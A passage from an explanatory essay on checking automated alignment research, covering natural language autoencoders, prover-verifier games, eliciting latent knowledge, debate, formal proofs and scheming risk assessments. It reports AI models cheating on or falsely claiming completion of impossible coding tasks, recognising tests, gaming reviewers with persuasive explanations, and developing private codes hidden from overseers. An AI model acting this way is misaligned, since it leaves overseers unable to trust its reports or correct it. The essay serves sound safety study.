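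Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs often made false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, an NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. People can't check a claim about what the model believes by reading the passage, as they can with a claim about the passage itself.

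*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed claims one at a time to find out which ones the rebuilding depends on. If the description said that a letter came from Paris, the test might change Paris to Rome and measure how much worse the rebuilt activity became. On an NLA for a Qwen model, the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2 per cent of specific claims made a detectable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed many claims that should have mattered. Even so, the score seems to come mainly from the general subject of the text.

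Dingeto also found a more worrying failure in small models that read invented stories. A program had filled in every detail of the stories, so the correct description was always known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and the reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false statements to rebuild the activity. It is as though the verbaliser wrote "she carried a lantern" whenever the story contained a key, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild a key from it. The rebuilt activity would be accurate, but a person reading the description would believe there was a lantern.

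Dingeto exposed the codes by giving the descriptions to a separately trained reconstructor. The share of coded statements that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true statements remained useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against a code like the lantern, which might survive translation as *lanterne*. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test, though it still wouldn't show how a person reads the descriptions.

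Descriptions don't always improve when reconstruction does. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several tests with known answers over 500 rounds of training. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing when a passage was written and which technique the model had used on a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these details may help a human auditor more than they help the reconstructor.

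Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activity. In the invented stories, this removed the codes. In a small pretrained language model, a simple detector could then read the chosen facts reliably, but a new verbaliser got them right less than half the time. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance, which they can't do for a concept nobody has thought of.

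These doubts also apply to the findings most relevant to safety. NLA descriptions often suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test when its written answers didn't mention one. Making the tests more realistic made such descriptions less common, or at least no more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that this state could represent artificial-sounding prompts or a benchmark's format. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who took this literally would treat a description as testimony.

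### Training models to show checkable work

A different approach is to reward a model for work that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI on school-level maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

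The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. In each round, a new verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, and the prover then trained against it.

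The verifiers became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions had to become subtler. Contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, until those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. But the helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The contractors also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although the researchers describe that part as a pilot with possible design flaws.

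The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that were hard to follow. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Nobody knows where a human reviewer and a future AAR would fall on this scale.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reached its answer. A model could find a proof by a bizarre route and then write a clean version that anyone can check. For an AAR, the clean argument would be enough whenever it settles whether a technique is safe.

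They suggest that separating the reasoning from the proof might also avoid the tax. An AAR could then search freely and write up its findings afterwards. But alignment techniques seldom come with anything like a proof, so reviewers would have to judge whether the write-up gives the real reason the technique works.

Rewarding AARs for explanations could make them avoid ideas that are hard to explain. Suppose the reward is a technique's benchmark score plus half the share of reviewers who accept the explanation. A familiar technique scores 0.78, and 90 per cent of reviewers accept its explanation. A strange one scores 0.95, but only 50 per cent accept. The rewards are

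familiar: 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.23

strange: 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.20

The agent would earn more by submitting the familiar technique. That might be an acceptable tradeoff, since people could diagnose the familiar technique when it failed. But the agent could also learn to write a more persuasive explanation of the strange technique. If this raised acceptance to 70 per cent, the reward would be 1.30, even if reviewers understood the technique no better.

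In the maths game, the researchers could penalise persuasive mistakes because they had the correct answers. With an AAR, researchers can usually measure the benchmark score but have no answer key for the explanation. They could create a partial one by removing one part of a technique at a time to see which parts improve the score, then training reviewers on explanations that credit the right part and explanations that credit the wrong one. This would work only for reasons that such experiments can reveal.

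In later attempts to reward better descriptions, models easily found other ways to satisfy the reward. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded NLAs for true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged. Doing this only briefly at the end of training worked much better. Dingeto rewarded a verbaliser for making claims that the rebuilding depended on. The verbaliser learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which raised the score, but its individual claims were no better grounded.

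### A translator that tells people what they expect

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described the underlying danger in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge". Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and other sensors. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and to do this well it may keep track of where the diamond really is. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, people will think the diamond is safe, but the system's internal activity may still contain the information that it is gone.

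People could train a translator to read this activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they are sure of the correct answer. Two different translators would do well in this training. One reports what the system's activity indicates about the diamond, and the other reports what a person would conclude from the camera footage. Both give the same answer whenever people are right, so people can't use the correct answers to tell them apart. The translators give different answers when the footage is misleading, which is when people need the translator.

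The same thing could happen with an alignment metric. Suppose an AAR invents one called settledness, which gives each model a reading based on its internal activity. A low reading means the model is honest only when it recognises a test. The AAR's internal activity contains this meaning, but people know the metric only as a number. They train a translator to say whether a low reading signals a problem, and reviewers approve or reject its answers after checking the model's results on honesty tests.

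The translator trains on low readings from 200 past models. The reviewers judge the readings from 190 of these models correctly. The other ten models passed every honesty test because they recognised the tests, so the reviewers wrongly decide that the readings from those ten are harmless.

| Past models | Truth about the low reading | Reviewers' judgement | Faithful translator | Translator that predicts the reviewers |
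|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | As the reviewers believe | Correct | Approved | Approved |
| 10 | A serious problem | "Harmless" | Rejected | Approved |
| **Total approved** | | | **190** | **200** |

Training on approval would favour the false translator because of the reviewers' mistakes. If the developers somehow found and removed the ten bad cases, the two translators would tie at 190.

Now a new model answers honestly in all 1,000 of its tests but gets a low reading. The faithful translator would warn that the model is probably recognising the tests. The other translator would say the reading is harmless and perhaps blame an unusual writing style. The reviewers would find this convincing because they would have concluded the same.

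The Alignment Research Center's report argued that developers may not be able to count on simplicity to lead training to the faithful translator when the machine's concepts are very unlike ours. That translator would need a long and complicated mapping from the machine's concepts to human ones, while a model of human judgement need not get any more complicated. So the risk of a false translation may be greatest for the strangest ideas. The report found possible ways for each of the many training methods it considered to fail in the worst case, but it didn't show that ordinary training usually produces a false translator.

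NLAs avoid part of this problem because their main reward is for rebuilding the activity, not for human approval. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope that a verbaliser might therefore be honest even when the model it describes is not. The problem could return if developers also rewarded descriptions that reviewers liked.

### Tests for a false translation

A useful test has to include cases where the true and false translations give different answers. A sample of ordinary cases may not include any. In the settledness example, the two translators disagree on only 5 per cent of past models. If testers picked 20 new models with the same mix, the chance that the translators would agree on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

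Testers should therefore write down the most plausible rival explanation and look for cases where the two explanations predict different readings. They could compare models that are honest everywhere with models that are honest only in obvious tests, then ask people to predict the readings using each explanation. If people who believe that low readings reflect an unusual writing style keep predicting wrongly, that explanation has failed, even if it sounds sensible. A control group given no explanation would show how many readings people can guess from the test results alone.

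Interventions provide harder cases. The developers could take a model with a low reading and disguise its honesty tests as everyday requests. The model should stay honest if the low reading is harmless, but start to lie if the reading means it relies on recognising tests. They could also train a model to tell tests from real use and see whether its reading falls. People should make their predictions before anyone runs the experiment, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits the result afterwards.

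NLAs have a mixed record on this kind of test. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activity from each version, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time.

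In another experiment, researchers changed a description to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction. If so, the result shows that the model's activity affects its choice, but not that the activity was a belief about rewards.

Predicting how a model would behave under different conditions seems harder. Bazzani and Mossing report a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which the task was to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods of reading internal activity, including NLAs, helped no more than reading the transcript, possibly because the activity from a single run contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, developers who want to know a technique's limits will have to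 vary the conditions themselves.

Finally, someone who had no part in producing the translation should try to use it with only the written explanation, without the translator's help or the examples that inspired it. "Lack" would fail this test because someone asked to pick out the "lack" answers would have no reason to choose the short ones. A private code like the lantern would also fail.

Several people should do this separately, and the testers should allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each sort 100 models, call 90 of them settled, and agree on 90. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

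κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so 90 per cent agreement is less impressive here than it sounds. The testers also need to compare each person's answers with the metric's readings, because two people who both believed the harmless explanation might agree perfectly and misjudge the same ten models.

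## Checking a technique that nobody can explain

Some techniques may never get a translation that passes such tests, but a developer would still have to decide whether to use them on its next model. In May 2026, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute warned that automated alignment research could lead developers to get such decisions badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

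Bowkis and colleagues focus on the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is safe to deploy, based on all the research. They treat a model as unsafe if it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The assessment could be a long formal report or one senior person's judgement. It has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a developer gives each of a hundred models a 1 per cent chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

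### How honest research could give a wrong answer

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear standards of success. Bowkis and colleagues call the rest "fuzzy". People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where people make systematic errors. A safety assessment depends on at least two of these: deciding what a test result implies about a model's behaviour in real use, and combining many results whose errors may be linked.

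Training agents on human approval makes such errors harder to find. Suppose reviewers always notice a missing control group but rarely notice that a test gives away the answers. Agents that learn from the reviewers' approval will include control groups but keep writing leaky tests. After enough training, most of the remaining errors will be ones that reviewers miss. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, but training adjusts an agent directly, thousands of times, to increase approval.

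Scientists have often held mistaken views for decades. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have that long to correct a mistake.

Agents can already mislead people without any hidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. These tasks were extreme, and people could easily catch the false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. In real alignment research, people often won't know the right answer.

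### Strange mistakes and arguments people can't evaluate

Bowkis and colleagues call a mistake "alien" if a human researcher would be unlikely to make it. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A reviewer might not think to check the file name, but would understand the problem once somebody mentioned it. Writing style could be a less obvious leak, because models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from small clues.

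An argument that people can't evaluate is a much harder problem. It might use concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb that an AI learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer could see every step and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

Developers can at least estimate how many strange mistakes they are missing. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them. Suppose the second team finds 40 of 50 planted errors, along with 12 genuine ones. If it also found 80 per cent of the genuine errors, there were about 15 and it missed about three.

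That estimate is only as good as the planted errors. People would probably have planted the kinds of error that people make and look for, which is a good reason to have an agent plant them instead. The exercise doesn't help with arguments that nobody can evaluate, because reviewers couldn't tell a planted flaw from a sound step they didn't understand.

### Judging alignment research like other science

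Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a lot of alignment research the way they evaluate physics or biology. A single score is rarely enough to judge such work. Researchers argue about what an experiment means, but their interpretations lead to predictions that further experiments can test. They can also settle some disputes with mathematics.

A technique based on an unfamiliar concept can still have testable implications. Relativity changed how physicists thought about space and time, yet they could compare its predictions with observations. An AAR's technique might imply that a model will stay honest after further training on unrelated tasks. Researchers could run that training and test the model's honesty even if they didn't understand the idea behind the technique.

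Carlsmith would also judge research partly by the process that produced it. If an agent does reliable work wherever people can check it, that is some reason to trust its work elsewhere. The strength of that reason depends on whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody can check, and he suggests having automated researchers run many experiments on that question.

His optimism applies only to AI that is about as good at research as the best people, not to AI that is far better. He doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it. Human experts might be in a similar position when evaluating superhuman research.

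He is also less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, which people have disagreed about for a very long time. Some alignment research is conceptual too. He says a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

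So Carlsmith and the institute's researchers both worry most about the final judgement. Carlsmith expects that a lot of checkable work can improve the methods for making that judgement, and is cautiously optimistic that developers can automate research at the level of top human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers have made minimal progress on training agents for the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. An unexplained technique makes the final judgement harder, even if it causes no trouble in the individual experiments.

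### Testing results on new cases

Researchers can run a held-out test on a technique they don't understand, using cases that neither the agents nor their methods have seen before. In Anthropic's spring experiment, for example, such tests showed that a method which worked on chat and maths made the student worse at coding.

The number of tests limits what researchers can conclude. Suppose a model behaves well in all n of its test conversations. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

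(1 − p)ⁿ

If n test conversations are all clean, a reasonable upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5 per cent. With 300 clean conversations, the limit is about 1 per cent. To lower it to one in a million, researchers would need about three million clean conversations. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a system that holds ten million conversations a day could fail ten times a day.

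The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real use. They won't be if the model can recognise a test, or if it would misbehave only when it had a real chance to take control of something important, a chance that nobody can safely offer it.

More test data won't fix a poor choice of measure. If a score meant to measure honesty actually measures politeness, a polite but dishonest model will score well on held-out cases too. So far, people have chosen most of the measures that AARs try to improve. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing their own, and a hidden flaw in one could then affect all the research that relies on it.

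### Proofs that a computer can check

People can also trust a result they don't understand if it has a formal proof, which is written so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, does this. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and starting assumptions, however strange the ideas that led to it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof.

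OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more manuscripts. The sign error shows how one mistake can undermine several papers that look like separate pieces of evidence.

OpenAI had announced a more famous result in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down in these equations, and the model produced a proof that it could. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

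Specialists interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the paper was "not written for humans". Some of the October manuscripts have the same problem. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read one and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

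A correct proof might be good enough for a safety guarantee, even if nobody enjoys reading it. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, which may differ from the intended one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, makes this point about its own set of 68 open problems. An AI wrote the formal statements of 18 of them, and Epoch AI warns that some may contain errors, so a model could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

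Suppose an AAR proves that a model controlling a company's computers will never take any action on a list of harmful ones. The list includes deleting the backups but not slowly corrupting them. Lean could accept the proof even if the model goes on to corrupt every backup. A careful reader of the list might notice the omission. If the theorem instead stated that the model's "settledness", the invented metric from the previous section, will always stay above 0.5, nobody would know what to look for.

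Mathematicians had agreed on what a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem must state long before an AI found one, but alignment researchers have no such agreement on how to state formally that a model is honest.

The explanation people read may also differ from the proof the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof doesn't match the written one. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that noticing this took two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch.

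Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result holds, but people who study the written argument to learn why it is true are relying on something Lean never checked. An alignment team could make the same mistake if it correctly concluded that a technique worked but misunderstood why, which could mislead it about when the technique would fail.

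Hansen also proves that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. This worst-case result rules out an automatic translator that is reliable on every text, but specialists can still check one translation carefully, as Hansen did.

### Debate and dividing up the problem

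When a whole argument is too long for a person to judge, AIs may be able to find the part that matters. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the institute's paper, and two colleagues proposed a method called debate. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one wins.

For example, one AI claims that a model's high honesty score isn't due to the model recognising the tests. Its opponent challenges one of the supporting claims, that none of the 40 test prompts looks artificial. They then argue only about prompt 17, so the person only has to read that prompt. The hope is that an honest opponent can always lead the person to the lie, which would make lying a losing strategy.

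In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for this to fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present an argument so large that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains a divisor.

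Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing what divides it. An honest opponent can therefore be sure that one of the two claims is false, but has to guess which. If the debaters keep splitting the range in half, the chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the person who checks the final claim will probably find it true and side with the liar.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

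In the example, the estimator would give each half a 50 per cent chance of containing no divisor. The number is prime only if neither half contains one, so the chance that it is prime is at most 50 per cent. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is too low, but it doesn't know where the divisor is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing effort as its opponent. The main condition is that the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. An argument with 100 essential steps isn't stable. Even if every step is true, an estimator could give each one a 99 per cent chance, and the conclusion would then have a chance of

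0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The prover would struggle to show that 99 per cent should have been 100. Some true claims about a technique may have no stable argument supporting them, or none that anyone can find.

The person at the end of the debate must also understand the final claim. If a debate about an AAR's technique ends with "settledness measures the right thing", the person still has to judge the unexplained concept, even after the debaters have divided up the problem. Bowkis and colleagues give a more ordinary example: how much an experiment on a small, specially trained model reveals about the next large one. Experts may disagree about that no matter how the debaters divide up the rest. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods lack a good way to recombine answers that are probabilities with linked errors.

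### A predictor that doesn't act

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of assistant, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. A developer could ask it for the probability that a model trained with an unexplained technique will cause a particular kind of harm.

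Suppose the predictor gives 80 per cent probability to the theory that the technique makes models honest, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent. It gives the other 20 per cent to the theory that the technique only teaches models to recognise tests, in which case the chance of harm is 30 per cent. The overall risk is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.061

or about 6 per cent. If the predictor had used only the likelier theory, it would have told the developer that the risk was 0.1 per cent. Nobody has to understand the technique to use the answer, which makes this kind of check attractive for ideas that people can't translate.

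People still have to know what the question means to the predictor. "Will the model copy its own files to an outside computer this year?" is fairly safe, because anyone can check the records later. "Will the model deceive its users?" is riskier, because the predictor's concept of deception may not match ours. The predictor might also have learned to predict what people would believe about the model instead of what it will do, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

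A developer could check the predictor's calibration on thousands of questions with known answers, but few of them would resemble the question of whether a new, more capable model will cause a catastrophe.

### Asking other models to repeat the work

A developer could also give the same research question to agents built on a different company's model. If these agents reach the first team's answer without knowing it, that answer is less likely to be the result of a quirk in the original model.

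Separately trained models can still have the same blind spots. They learn from much of the same text and research, and are often trained on the approval of people with similar biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for replication, because a developer would normally choose the most accurate models to do it.

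Bowkis and colleagues point out that shared methods and assumptions also link research results. Two teams that use the same unexplained concept could make the same mistake even if their models are completely different. If the concept has no name, they may not realise they are both using it.

### Ten studies that depend on one concept

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but it may be much higher if they all depend on the same assumption about how models behave.

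Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose each study has a 90 per cent chance of reporting "safe" if the model is safe, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. One "safe" report is therefore three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, ten such reports favour safety by

3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 to 1

Now suppose that all ten studies use one concept that nobody can explain, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the concept is worthless. If it is, each study has a 90 per cent chance of reporting "safe" whatever the model is like. For a safe model, the chance of ten "safe" reports is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, either way. For an unsafe model, it is

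0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0349

The reports are now only about 10 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Almost all of the 0.0349 comes from the possibility that the concept is worthless.

If the developer thought beforehand that one model in five was unsafe, the first calculation would put the remaining risk at about 1 in 236,000, and the second would put it at 1 in 41, or about 2.4 per cent.

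Extra studies of the same kind hardly help. With n studies and a probability q that the concept is worthless, the ratio is

1 / [q + (1 − q)/3ⁿ]

which can never be higher than 1/q:

| Chance that the concept is worthless | Three studies | Ten studies | Limit for any number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | None |
| 0.1% | 26 to 1 | 983 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 21 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
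| 10% | 7.5 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 30% | 3.1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |

At 10 per cent, three studies provide most of the evidence that a million could. AARs can produce studies very cheaply, so a developer could easily collect an impressive number of them without gaining much more reason to deploy the model.

Using different concepts would help more. If five of the ten studies used one concept and five used another, each with a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, the ratio would rise to about 93 to 1. This assumes the two concepts wouldn't fail for the same reason.

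The developer could also test the concept on a model that researchers had deliberately made unsafe. With the same numbers as before, a sound study would report "unsafe" 70 per cent of the time and a worthless one 10 per cent. One correct "unsafe" report would cut the chance that the concept is worthless from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The ratio for the original ten studies would then rise to about 64 to 1.

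But that lower figure applies to models like the one in the test. The concept might track a side effect of how researchers made that model unsafe, or something that disappears in more capable models. Somebody who understood the concept could look for these problems, but until somebody does understand it, nobody can say whether the right figure for the next model is 1, 10 or 30 per cent, and the table shows how much depends on that figure.

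### Compressing the research

With thousands of automated studies, reviewers might not have time to check which ones share an assumption. A developer could ask an agent to pick the few most important studies, but people would then have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest what they call "compactification", in which the agent produces a small number of new results that capture the findings of the whole body of research. A second agent reads only these new results and tries to predict the conclusions of the original studies. More accurate predictions earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to improve that score.

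For example, an agent might replace 500 studies of a technique with five new experiments. If a second agent can use them to predict the conclusions of 450 of the 500 studies, and couldn't have guessed as many without them, the five experiments have kept most of the information. People could examine five experiments in detail, and they would have fewer links between results to worry about.

Compression wouldn't remove an error that all 500 studies shared, because the five experiments would have to reproduce it to score well. The two agents might also communicate through a concept that people lack, as the two halves of a natural language autoencoder can develop a private code. A developer could partly guard against this by having people make the predictions too. If the second agent got 450 predictions right and human experts did no better than guessing, the summary would be short, but people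 still wouldn't understand it.

### Use it, wait or do without

A developer with a technique that works but that nobody can explain could limit its use to conditions where it has been tested. This makes sense for a narrow job with quick feedback, such as reducing flattery in a model that is already in use. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to deploy a more capable model, because the technique has not been tested on that model.

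Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest a way to keep track of this difference. The person responsible for a decision keeps a register of everything they don't understand and records whether the decision depends on it. For Overlap Density, the method from Anthropic's spring experiment, two entries might look like this:

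| What the person doesn't understand | Does the decision depend on it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Why 89 per cent confidence works best, when training a small research model | No, because tests measure the result directly | Record the gap and continue |
| The same thing, when training a more capable model that nobody can fully test | Yes | Find out, rely on someone who can be shown to understand it, or don't go ahead |

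Barrett and colleagues accept that nobody can understand every part of a complex system. A manager may rely on an engineer's understanding if the manager can justify that trust. But when an AAR invents a concept, the AI may be the only one that understands it. Relying on the AI's understanding would require evidence that the AI is trustworthy, which is often what the safety assessment was supposed to establish. Barrett and colleagues have tried their method on two examples but haven't yet tested whether it accurately measures a decision-maker's understanding.

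The developer could instead wait for an explanation. OpenAI did something similar in October, when it announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Waiting does little harm when the result is a theorem, but while a developer waits to understand an alignment technique, competitors may carry on building more capable models, and an explanation may never come.

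The third option is to accept only techniques that people can explain. In the spring experiment, EM Posterior, which people can explain, slightly outscored Overlap Density, so this rule might not have reduced performance. But EM Posterior's PGR was 0.19 below that of the best method, so the rule would have reduced performance considerably if nobody could explain that method. Legibility training can cause a similar loss.

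Some people would object that the rule gives up too much. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue for explainable theories, partly because a system that only predicts is harder to supervise and its limits are harder to map. As a caveat, they raise the possibility that AIs will make discoveries using mathematics that they can explain to one another but not to people, in which case "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that building superintelligence safely will require a deep understanding of how it works, but that people needn't have this understanding themselves if AIs are doing the building.

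The objection is strongest where mistakes show up quickly. Meteorologists can use a neural network without being able to explain it, because they compare its forecasts with the weather every day and can go back to an older method if it starts to fail. An AI developer may not be able to go back if the first failure is a model that people can no longer correct.
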